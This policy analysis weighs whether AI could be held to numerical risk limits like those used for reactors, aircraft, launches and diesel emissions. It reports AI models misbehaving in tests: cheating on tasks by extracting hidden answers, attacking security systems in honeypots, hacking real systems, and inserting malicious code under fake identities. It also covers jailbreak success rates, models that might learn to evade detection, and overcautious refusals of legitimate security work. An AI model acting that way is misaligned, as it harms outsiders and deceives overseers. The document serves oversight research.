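The NRC's newest licensing rule, Part 53, relies more heavily on calculation. Applicants propose their own risk measures and the objectives for them, and they use probabilistic risk assessment to classify safety equipment and plan for emergencies (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The NRC announced the rule in March 2026 as the first new reactor licensing framework in decades (NRC, 2026). It is optional and took effect on April 29 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*).

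The provision, as published in the eCFR, requires these objectives to be "acceptable to" the NRC but contains no number. The NRC also said, in a passage quoted by K&L Gates, that a licensee does not have to demonstrate continuously that it is meeting them. So the calculation matters mainly when the NRC decides whether to license a design. Once a plant is running, NRC inspectors monitor things they can observe, such as events that could start an accident and the condition of the barriers that contain radioactive material.

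All of this may change again. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and NRC staff have since proposed fixed, data-backed thresholds for sorting reactor events into categories. These would leave less to case-by-case judgement, but setting them requires data.

### Aircraft and rockets

The best-known risk limit in aviation comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which requires any failure condition that would be catastrophic for an airliner to be "extremely improbable". The FAA interprets this in its guidance as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

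The figure comes from the observed accident rate. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with perhaps a tenth caused by failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. The authorities made a rough assumption that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that at this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of experiencing a given catastrophic failure at least once.

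Manufacturers can calculate whether hardware meets the target because they know how often the parts fail. But Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement excluded software faults. They quote the aviation software standard of the time, which set no numerical requirement for software because its drafters had looked for ways to estimate the probability of remaining errors and did not have enough confidence in the available methods.

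The current standard, DO-178C, keeps that approach. It assigns software to one of five levels according to how serious a failure would be. Developers of the most critical software must meet 71 objectives, such as tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and thoroughly testing the program's decision logic. The objectives concern how people develop and check the software, and none sets a maximum failure rate.

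Other industries have struggled with the same problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

An agency regulating AI could cite DO-178C as a precedent, because aviation authorities are committed to numerical safety targets but chose process requirements where they could not verify a number. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this arrangement in a 1993 paper as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method". In a 2011 article they complained that industry had collected little hard evidence on how well the recommended practices work.

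AI developers would also struggle to copy the practices themselves. An aircraft programmer can point to the lines of code that carry out a requirement, but a frontier model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can trace a requirement such as "do not help anyone make a pathogen" to a particular part of the model with similar confidence.

A draft guide from British nuclear regulators, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, instead told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs a lower failure rate, its designers must add a separate safety system. An AI regulator could similarly limit how much protection it assumes a model's safeguards provide. It would then look for protection elsewhere, for instance from companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

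Space launch rules come closest to limiting harm itself. Under the FAA's 2020 licensing rules, an operator must show that the expected number of public casualties is no more than 0.0001 per launch. The risk to any one person must be no more than one in a million.

Suppose a rocket has a 5% chance of breaking up over a certain region, its debris would endanger 1,000 square metres (0.001 square kilometres), and ten people live in each square kilometre. The expected number of casualties is 0.05 × 0.001 × 10, or five in 10,000, which is too high. If the operator moves the flight path to a region with one person per square kilometre, the figure falls to five in 100,000 and the launch can go ahead. The operator could instead build a more reliable rocket. OMB wants performance standards to allow this kind of flexibility, and this one does so without requiring any observed casualties.

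The calculation works because rockets fail fairly often, debris follows known physics, and census data show how many people live in an area. But the expected number of casualties doesn't show how severe an accident could be. A one-in-10,000 chance of one casualty and a one-in-a-billion chance of 100,000 casualties have the same expected value, although many people would want a stricter rule for the second. A limit for AI would probably have to specify the size of the disaster as well as its probability.

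| Field | What regulators limit | Figure | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Frequency of core damage, as a guide to decisions | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Equipment failure records, accident sequences, estimates of human error |
| Aircraft systems | Probability of each catastrophic failure condition | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Failure rates of parts, analysis of how failures combine |
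| Aircraft software | No failure rate; developers meet process objectives | None | Reviews, tests, links from requirements to code |
| Space launch | Expected casualties among the public | 1 in 10,000 per launch | Launch failures, debris models, population data |

### Calculating the risk from an AI model

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for applying such limits to AI. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept. AI companies had instead set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company adds safeguards or holds back a release.

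The paper considered two ways to use a risk threshold. A company could estimate a model's risk and compare it directly with the limit, or it could use the limit to set capability thresholds and then make its decisions by testing capabilities. The paper recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk were not yet reliable, and giving risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved. This resembles nuclear regulation, in which a public health goal helps to determine requirements that inspectors can check.

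*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk and do not express the risk as a likelihood and severity of harm. Many also rely on *marginal risk*, the amount by which a model raises risk above a baseline, and they choose different baselines. A limit on marginal risk can also let total risk increase over successive releases. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth may be about 2.6 times as risky as the model that came before the first.

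Researchers have begun to develop the missing calculations. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic risk assessment from industries such as nuclear power. In a 2025 pilot study, Murray and colleagues showed experts the results of AI models on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and asked them to estimate probabilities. A larger project by some of the same researchers, published in late 2025, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers broke each attack into steps. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, then estimated how an AI model with a given test score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the resulting damage.

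The risk of cyberattacks is relatively easy to estimate because criminals carry them out every day, so analysts can start from a known rate. The example below uses invented figures to show how the arithmetic works for a pathogen attack, which has no such rate.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people who attempt an attack each year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempter gets past the model's safeguards | 1% | 10% |
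| Chance that the model's help makes the difference between failing and producing the pathogen | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that the release kills more than 1,000 people | 1% | 10% |
| **Yearly probability of the disaster** | **1 in 10 million** | **1 in 1,000** |

Each estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, which would be quite good for questions like these, but the lowest and highest answers differ by a factor of 10,000. The range is narrower if the errors are independent, because some will cancel out. If each row is a 90% range, the combined 90% range then runs from about one in a million to one in 10,000. But the errors may well not be independent, because an analyst who underestimates attackers in one row will probably do so in others.

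Suppose the legal limit is one in 100,000, the middle of the range. A developer could use the lower figures to report that its model is well below the limit, and a critic could use the higher figures to report that it is far above, without either making an arithmetical mistake. Better evaluations would reduce the uncertainty in the middle two rows, which cover the safeguards and the model's usefulness. But even if testers determined both exactly, the combined range would still span a factor of about 26, because testing the model can't show how many people want to attack or how a release would unfold.

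Researchers have also tried to learn more from each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a dangerous answer, even when that probability was tiny. They found that the highest probability in a sample of prompts rises predictably as the sample grows. By extending this trend, they could forecast a model's behavior over up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

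This partly avoids the limitation of the 3/n bound, which is based only on the absence of failures and not on how close the model came to one. A developer who had tested a million queries could forecast the worst of the next billion. But the forecast is an extrapolation, like the trend line through the bug fixes, and it applies only to queries that resemble the tested ones. It also covers only how often a model will give a dangerous answer, so someone would still have to estimate how often such an answer leads to deaths.

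Engineers disagree about the value of numerical claims about design faults, and some would conclude that regulators should not use probabilities. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that practitioners they respected saw such claims as "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Littlewood and Strigini themselves supported the calculations, because if one shows few grounds for confidence in a system, people have learned something useful before deploying it. They also wanted engineers to state how confident they were in each claim.

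### Applying the four attributes to AI

The NRC's attributes help distinguish limits that an AI regulator could use now from those it could not. The table compares a limit on a model's score in a test of dangerous capability with a limit on the yearly probability of mass casualties.

| NRC attribute | Limit on a capability score | Limit on the probability of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable or calculable | Yes. Testers can measure the score | In form only. Developers can calculate a figure, but key inputs are guesses |
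| Objective criteria | Partly. A regulator can set a pass mark, but has no data that tie it to a level of harm | Weakly. Competent analysts could disagree about whether the same model passes |
| Flexibility | Yes. Developers choose how to keep the score down | Yes, and more of it. Developers can also rely on protections outside the model |
| Missing the criterion is not itself an accident | Yes, if testing comes before release and the model stays contained | Yes for a calculation made before release. No if the regulator waits for events |

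The score limit works better than the claim that catastrophic outcomes cannot be measured would suggest. Its main weakness is that the pass mark is hard to set, because nobody can yet say how far a given score is from the point at which a model would make a pathogen attack likely. Engineers, by contrast, can say how much pressure a containment building will withstand, so they know how much margin remains when it fails a leak test. A regulator could set a low pass mark to allow for this uncertainty, but it would not know how low was enough, and a new model might jump from well below the danger point to well above it between tests.

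The fourth attribute also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after finding a problem. It can if the model runs only on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. For a model with published weights, the regulator would need the test result before release, and a larger margin.

The probability limit fails mostly because its inputs are poor, and a regulator could reduce the harm by specifying which figure in the range must meet the limit. If the rule applies to the middle estimate, a developer faces no penalty for being very uncertain. In the pathogen example, its model would narrowly pass a limit of one in 100,000. If the rule applies to the upper end of the 90% range, the same model exceeds the limit by a factor of ten, and the developer has a reason to gather better evidence. But no test can measure two of the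 four rows, so the developer might do all the research it could and still fail. In the example, even if the developer knew the other two rows exactly, the upper end would still be about one in 20,000, five times the limit.

The regulator would then have effectively banned the model because of uncertainty about attackers and epidemics that the developer can do little to reduce. Some people would accept that for a disaster of this size. An agency that did not want this result could follow Koessler and colleagues and use the calculation to choose which capabilities to limit and how strictly, but judge compliance by the tests.

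## What AI evaluations measure, and how far that is from harm

An agency that judged compliance by tests would be using scores as a proxy for catastrophic harm. Developers, and perhaps models, may behave differently once a legal limit depends on the result. But even a test run in good faith measures something several steps removed from harm.

An evaluation may test a model's safeguards, its *capabilities* (such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a web browser), or its *propensities* (such as whether it breaks a rule to finish a task). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against confusing capability with propensity. If a model completes a task once, testers still know little about when it would attempt the task unprompted, how reliably it would succeed, or whether it would have the access needed to do damage.

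A regulator can also count *precursors*, which are observable, less harmful events on the same causal path as a catastrophe. One example is an AI agent attacking a stranger's computer without being told to. Because these events happen in the real world, nobody has to argue that they resemble real-world conditions.

### From a score to a catastrophe

For a high score on a capability test to end in mass casualties, all of the following must be true:

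1. The score reflects what the model can really do.
2. That ability is useful outside the test.
3. Someone wants to use the model to cause harm, or the model itself tends to act harmfully.
4. The defences fail. These include the model's refusals, the developer's filters and monitoring, and protections elsewhere in society.
5. The resulting harm is catastrophic and not merely serious.

A developer who reports a low score is claiming that the first of the five steps in the chain fails, and that the other four are therefore not a concern.

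The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. The report gives three reasons for this gap. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. Benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

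### What the model can really do

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

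The result depended on how METR scored the cheating. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted it as success, the estimate was above 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

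If a law had set the limit at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under the first method and failed under the other two. It is not obvious which method the law should use. A model that finds a hidden answer has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, but it has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, which a regulator might care about more.

Sometimes the tasks themselves are faulty. In the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, models add features to real software projects, and hidden tests check the results. OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), because models had increasingly seen material from SWE-bench Verified in training. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

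OpenAI then audited the tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the whole set). Experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and in July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

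The faults can raise or lower a score. Some hidden tests reject correct solutions because they require details that are missing from the instructions. Others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A model with a score of 80.3% passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the model's passes were on broken tasks. With the agents' lower count, the minimum is 56. The model may have solved some of these properly, since a badly written task is not always impossible, but a regulator who saw only the score could not tell whether it had.

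Even a faultless test can establish only a lower bound on a model's capability, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the instructions, tools or extra training that would bring it out.

Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In one benchmark, it exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. Another team then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

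Many product tests only have to show that a product can do something. If a rule says that a car must be able to stop within 50 metres, one successful stop shows that it can. A limit on a dangerous capability requires evidence that a model *cannot* do something, and a failed attempt is weak evidence of that. If the law had capped scores on the benchmark above at 50%, GPT-4 Turbo would have complied easily until someone found a better method, and would then have exceeded the cap even though the model had not changed.

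### Whether the ability helps anyone

AI models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks when *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help beginners in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

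Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and the researchers suggest that beginners could not tell when a model was wrong or what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This is good evidence that a model can score high on benchmarks without making a beginner competent. It is much weaker evidence that AI did not help, because few people in either group succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters, or it could have more than doubled it.

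The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Hong and colleagues also found signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining data from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. If a rule prohibited releasing any model that more than doubled beginners' success, the estimate would be below the limit but the top of the range would be above it, so the agency would have to say which one counts.

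Trials are also slow compared with AI development. Two new models came out while this one was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case. Their trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

In biology, the benchmarks seem to have overstated how useful the models were. Benchmarks can also miss problems. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

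### Harmful people and harmful tendencies

Testing a model cannot show how many people want to misuse it, but testers can look for harmful tendencies in the model itself.

Some evaluations use a *honeypot*, a situation that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI then turned the hardest tasks from that test into honeypots, in which a model could attack the security systems around it instead of solving the problem. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI cautioned that the models were tested without their usual cyber safeguards and that the figures do not describe normal use.

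The 56% is more informative than the zero. Barnett and Thiergart point out that honeypots can reveal bad behaviour but cannot provide strong evidence of good behaviour. A series of tests with no attempts only sets an upper bound on the rate of attempts, and only for the conditions tested.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format, for instance whether the model picks from a list of answers or writes its own. A model that scored 95% in one format might therefore fail a pass mark of 90% in another. The size of the difference also varied widely between models, so a regulator could not apply one standard correction to all of them.

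### Whether the defences hold

OpenAI also tested Astra's resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still complied with the other 8.5%, as Fortune (2026) noted. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

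The real chance could be lower, because OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring that may stop a request the model would have answered. It could also be higher, because attackers can reuse a jailbreak that works.

Evaluations also provide almost no evidence about whether the final harm would be catastrophic, so an agency would have to take estimates of its severity from other fields.

### How measurements become verdicts

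Developers already have to make decisions with this kind of evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, though the definition gives no number for "many". A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

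On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It based this on preliminary evaluations and expert opinion.

In further testing, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material before. So it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. When experts had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found ways to take control of both. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

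OpenAI's conclusion was probably right, since all the evidence supported it, but it depended on judgment as well as test scores. A perfect score shows only that a model is at least as good as the test can measure, and OpenAI had to decide that success against one browser and one operating system was enough to infer success against many critical systems. A company can use a threshold like this to make its own decisions. But if an agency wrote the same words into a rule, it would be hard to prosecute a developer that decided its model fell just short.

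"Cannot rule out" is a sensible verdict when tests provide only lower bounds, because it does not treat a lack of proof as proof of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers reached similar verdicts in 2025 and added safeguards as a precaution. A law could do the same by requiring stronger safeguards unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. But as models improve, developers would be able to rule out less and less, and the rule would eventually apply to nearly every frontier model. Its practical effect would then depend on the safeguards it required. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with what its *Safety overview* (2026) called significantly strengthened protections.

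The AI developers xAI and Magic have set thresholds in their voluntary frameworks as scores on capability benchmarks, according to Bengio and colleagues. An agency could do the same, and developers would then know whether they complied. However, such a limit is only as good as the benchmark, and OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Pro suggests that a benchmark can seem sound and be found badly flawed within months.

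### Why some people think tests are good enough

A rough measurement can be adequate if the model is far from the danger point. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The range is wide, but even its upper end is under six hours. METR was studying two dangers, AI that automates AI research and AI that copies itself beyond human control, and concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement for both.

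This argument weakens as models improve and the margin shrinks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could no longer rely on the time horizon. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. Experts can reach a reasonable conclusion by combining several imperfect tests. This is a good reason to have experts judge the evidence, but a weaker reason to set a fixed pass mark, because no single score determined METR's conclusion.

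The model's open misbehaviour also partly reassured METR. Since OpenAI had caught and reported it, METR thought OpenAI would probably catch something worse too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A regulator who capped the rate of bad behaviour would want a lower rate to mean a safer model, but METR's reasoning suggests it may not always. METR also warned the public against treating its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had a contractual right to approve what METR published.

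Barnett and Thiergart, who are among the stronger critics of relying on evaluations, accept that tests could in principle show that people cannot misuse a current model. Regulators need to know only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. If testers are better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities and still cannot make it dangerous, attackers probably cannot either. Developers can give testers an advantage by providing a version with no safety training, or by letting them train the model further on dangerous tasks.

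That would be a reasonable basis for a limit aimed at amateurs, who have little money or expertise. It is less convincing against governments, whose experts may be better than the testers. It also fails if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, because attackers could do everything the testers did. It does not address a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had brought out. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that current evaluations were very unlikely to meet the conditions even for misuse.

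A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), proposes that any regulation based on evaluations should require developers to state and defend their assumptions, and to stop development if they cannot. An agency could add this requirement to a score limit, but it would then have to judge the quality of arguments as well as check results.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, argues that policymakers should not wait for observed harm and that modelling, simulation and adversarial testing are legitimate evidence. It also acknowledges that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, and it calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". The report's argument is a good reason for an agency to use test results when it decides whether to act, but it does not follow that a particular score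 should determine which models are legal.

### What a pass mark trades off

Any pass mark produces two kinds of mistake. A *false pass* allows a dangerous model onto the market, and a *false alarm* keeps a safe one off it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit 200 models and 20 of them are dangerous. A lenient pass mark stops 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, while a strict one stops 95% and 40%.

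| Invented example | Lenient pass mark | Strict pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass (false passes) | 4 | 1 |
| Safe models that fail (false alarms) | 18 | 72 |
| All models that pass | 166 | 109 |

The strict mark prevents three false passes but causes 54 more false alarms. If each false alarm costs $50 million in delays and lost benefits, the extra ones cost $2.7 billion. Suppose each false pass has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Preventing three of them is then worth $3 billion, so the strict mark is slightly better. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, preventing them is worth $300 million, and the lenient mark is much better.

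Circular A-4 asks agencies to compare alternatives in roughly this way, but an agency could not do it from test results alone. It would also need to know how likely a dangerous model is to cause a disaster, which depends on attackers, defences and everything else that happens after testing.

The agency would also struggle to fill in the table. Medical researchers can measure a screening test's accuracy by checking which patients later turn out to have the disease. With AI, a false pass may go unnoticed until a disaster, and a false alarm may never be discovered because nobody gets to use the model.

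### Safeguard strength and precursor rates

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by regulating something closer to the harm. For misuse, the best candidate is probably the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards. Safeguards would either pass or fail the candidate rule that requires them to withstand 500 hours of expert attempts.

Attackers could still succeed where the experts failed. If the experts' chance of success is the same in every hour, 500 hours without a success is consistent with a true rate as high as one success every 167 hours. At that rate, a hundred equally skilled attackers who each spent ten hours could expect about six successes between them. The regulator can require more hours of testing, but it can't be sure that the testers will think of everything that attackers will.

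Safeguard tests also have gaps. Bengio and colleagues note that users can get around safeguards by splitting a harmful task into smaller steps. A developer could also satisfy a rule on safeguard strength with a model that refuses almost everything. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work at launch, and Fortune gave the example of someone who asks for help fixing a security flaw and is refused because the model misclassifies the request as an attack. The rule would therefore also need to limit how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

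Regulators could limit how often models show precursors of the harm they might cause without a malicious user. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, accidentally produced some of the best data on such precursors while testing seven models on simulated computer networks in July 2026. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

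AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade its maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. On the day AISI disclosed the incident, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation had found similar behaviour.

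Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. But the models differed greatly.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 7%, by the 3/n bound |

The intervals understate the true uncertainty because they were calculated as if the runs were independent. In fact, one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused its accounts and materials. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

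Still, a regulator could turn this into a usable limit. For instance, it could require that agents take unsanctioned action against outsiders in fewer than one in 10,000 runs under normal operating conditions. A developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to support a claim of compliance, which is feasible. A breach would usually do limited damage and leave time to fix the problem, so the limit would also have the fourth attribute in the NRC's guidance.

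A limit on precursors works only if someone notices them. AISI discovered the incident because an agent's use of the anonymity network Tor set off a general security alert. AISI has since begun checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

It is also hard to say how many precursors make a catastrophe likely. AISI found no real-world harm from the 19 actions. The actions were not independent, but even if they had been, that result would be consistent with a harm rate of up to about 15%. AISI said that several of them came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Nuclear analysts have records of how often backup generators fail, but nobody has similar records of how often software maintainers spot malicious code written by AI.

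In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI treated a precursor as grounds for action, citing both the Hugging Face incident and early test results on Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. Acting on precursors helps least against a deliberate attack with a pathogen, because someone who used a model to prepare one in secret might leave no lesser incidents for a regulator to count.

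## What happens to a test once a legal limit depends on it

Developers or researchers ran most of the tests described so far to learn something about a model. If a law barred the sale of any model that failed, developers would also have a strong reason to want a pass, regardless of what the test showed about the model. Regulators have faced this problem before, most clearly in controlling diesel exhaust.

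Coglianese and Nash's *The Law of the Test* (2017) is a study of that history. A performance standard is supposed to require an outcome, but in practice it requires a firm to pass a test, and passing leads to the outcome only to the extent that the test resembles actual use. The flexibility that OMB values makes it easier to exploit differences between the test and actual use, because a firm can choose a method that works only under test conditions.

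### Engines that passed in the laboratory

In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency limited new truck engines' emissions of nitrogen oxide, which contributes to ozone pollution. The official laboratory test averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015).

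Seven companies, which together had about 95% of the US market, sold engines whose onboard computers kept emissions within the limit under test conditions. During long highway runs, the computers changed the settings to save fuel, and emissions rose to as much as three times the limit. EPA counted 1.3 million such engines. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

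EPA found out partly by accident. One of its engineers, Leo Breton, had invented a portable device that measured a vehicle's exhaust as it drove. His colleagues fitted it to a couple of trucks in Virginia while collecting data for a different regulation, and noticed that the emission controls were not operating as expected. Around the same time, an engine manufacturer anonymously sent EPA data about its competitors. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) reports that the road tests showed emissions two, three or even ten times the standard.

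The device was not yet accurate enough for court, so EPA had the manufacturers bring in engines for laboratory tests that imitated driving on the road. The same engines gave very different results on the official test and on slightly modified versions of it. EPA could also withhold the certificates the companies needed to sell new engines. The companies settled in 1998 for $83.4 million in penalties and more than $1 billion in total costs.

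EPA then changed what it measured. An average lets an engine offset high emissions at one speed with low emissions at another, so EPA and California's regulator added "not-to-exceed" limits, which apply across many kinds of driving and became mandatory from the 2007 model year. EPA also adopted portable measurement as an official method, and manufacturers now have to test engines already in service. Under the eCFR's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2005), EPA may void the certificate of a manufacturer that fails to do this testing.

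Even the wider test had gaps. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* points out that a truck's exhaust can become too cool for the emission controls to work when the truck idles for a long time, and that the federal procedure at the time did not include long idling.

The companies denied breaking the law and had some defenders. An article from the Independent Institute, a think tank, describes the engines as meeting EPA's dictates but not its "unwritten aim". Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004) object in *Regulating by Litigation* that EPA used a lawsuit to impose requirements that it should have put through public rulemaking. Caterpillar, one of the seven companies, helped fund their work. The objection still has some force, because a company needs to know in advance what the law requires. But the law already prohibited "defeat devices", which switch off emission controls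 outside the test, so the manufacturers could not assume that passing the test was enough.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen did much the same thing with cars. An official test runs the car on rollers through a fixed driving procedure. In September 2015 EPA accused the company of installing software that detected this procedure and turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. EPA estimated that the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, according to the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold 11 million of them worldwide between 2009 and 2015, including nearly half a million in the United States.

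The deception lasted almost seven years. It came to light because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road. California's regulator then ran its own tests and investigation, and the EPA issued guidance on a screening test for defeat devices.

EPA had already learned from the trucks that laboratory results could be misleading. PEER, a campaign group, criticised it for not applying that lesson to cars. Testing trucks on the road had done little to protect against the same trick in cars.

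### Known tests and recognised tests

A firm can also satisfy a test honestly and still miss its purpose. Early US air bags had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man. Manufacturers designed for that dummy, and the bags killed some children and small adults in otherwise minor crashes. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes a similar problem with child-resistant medicine bottles, which adults found so hard to open that some left them open, increasing the risk of poisoning.

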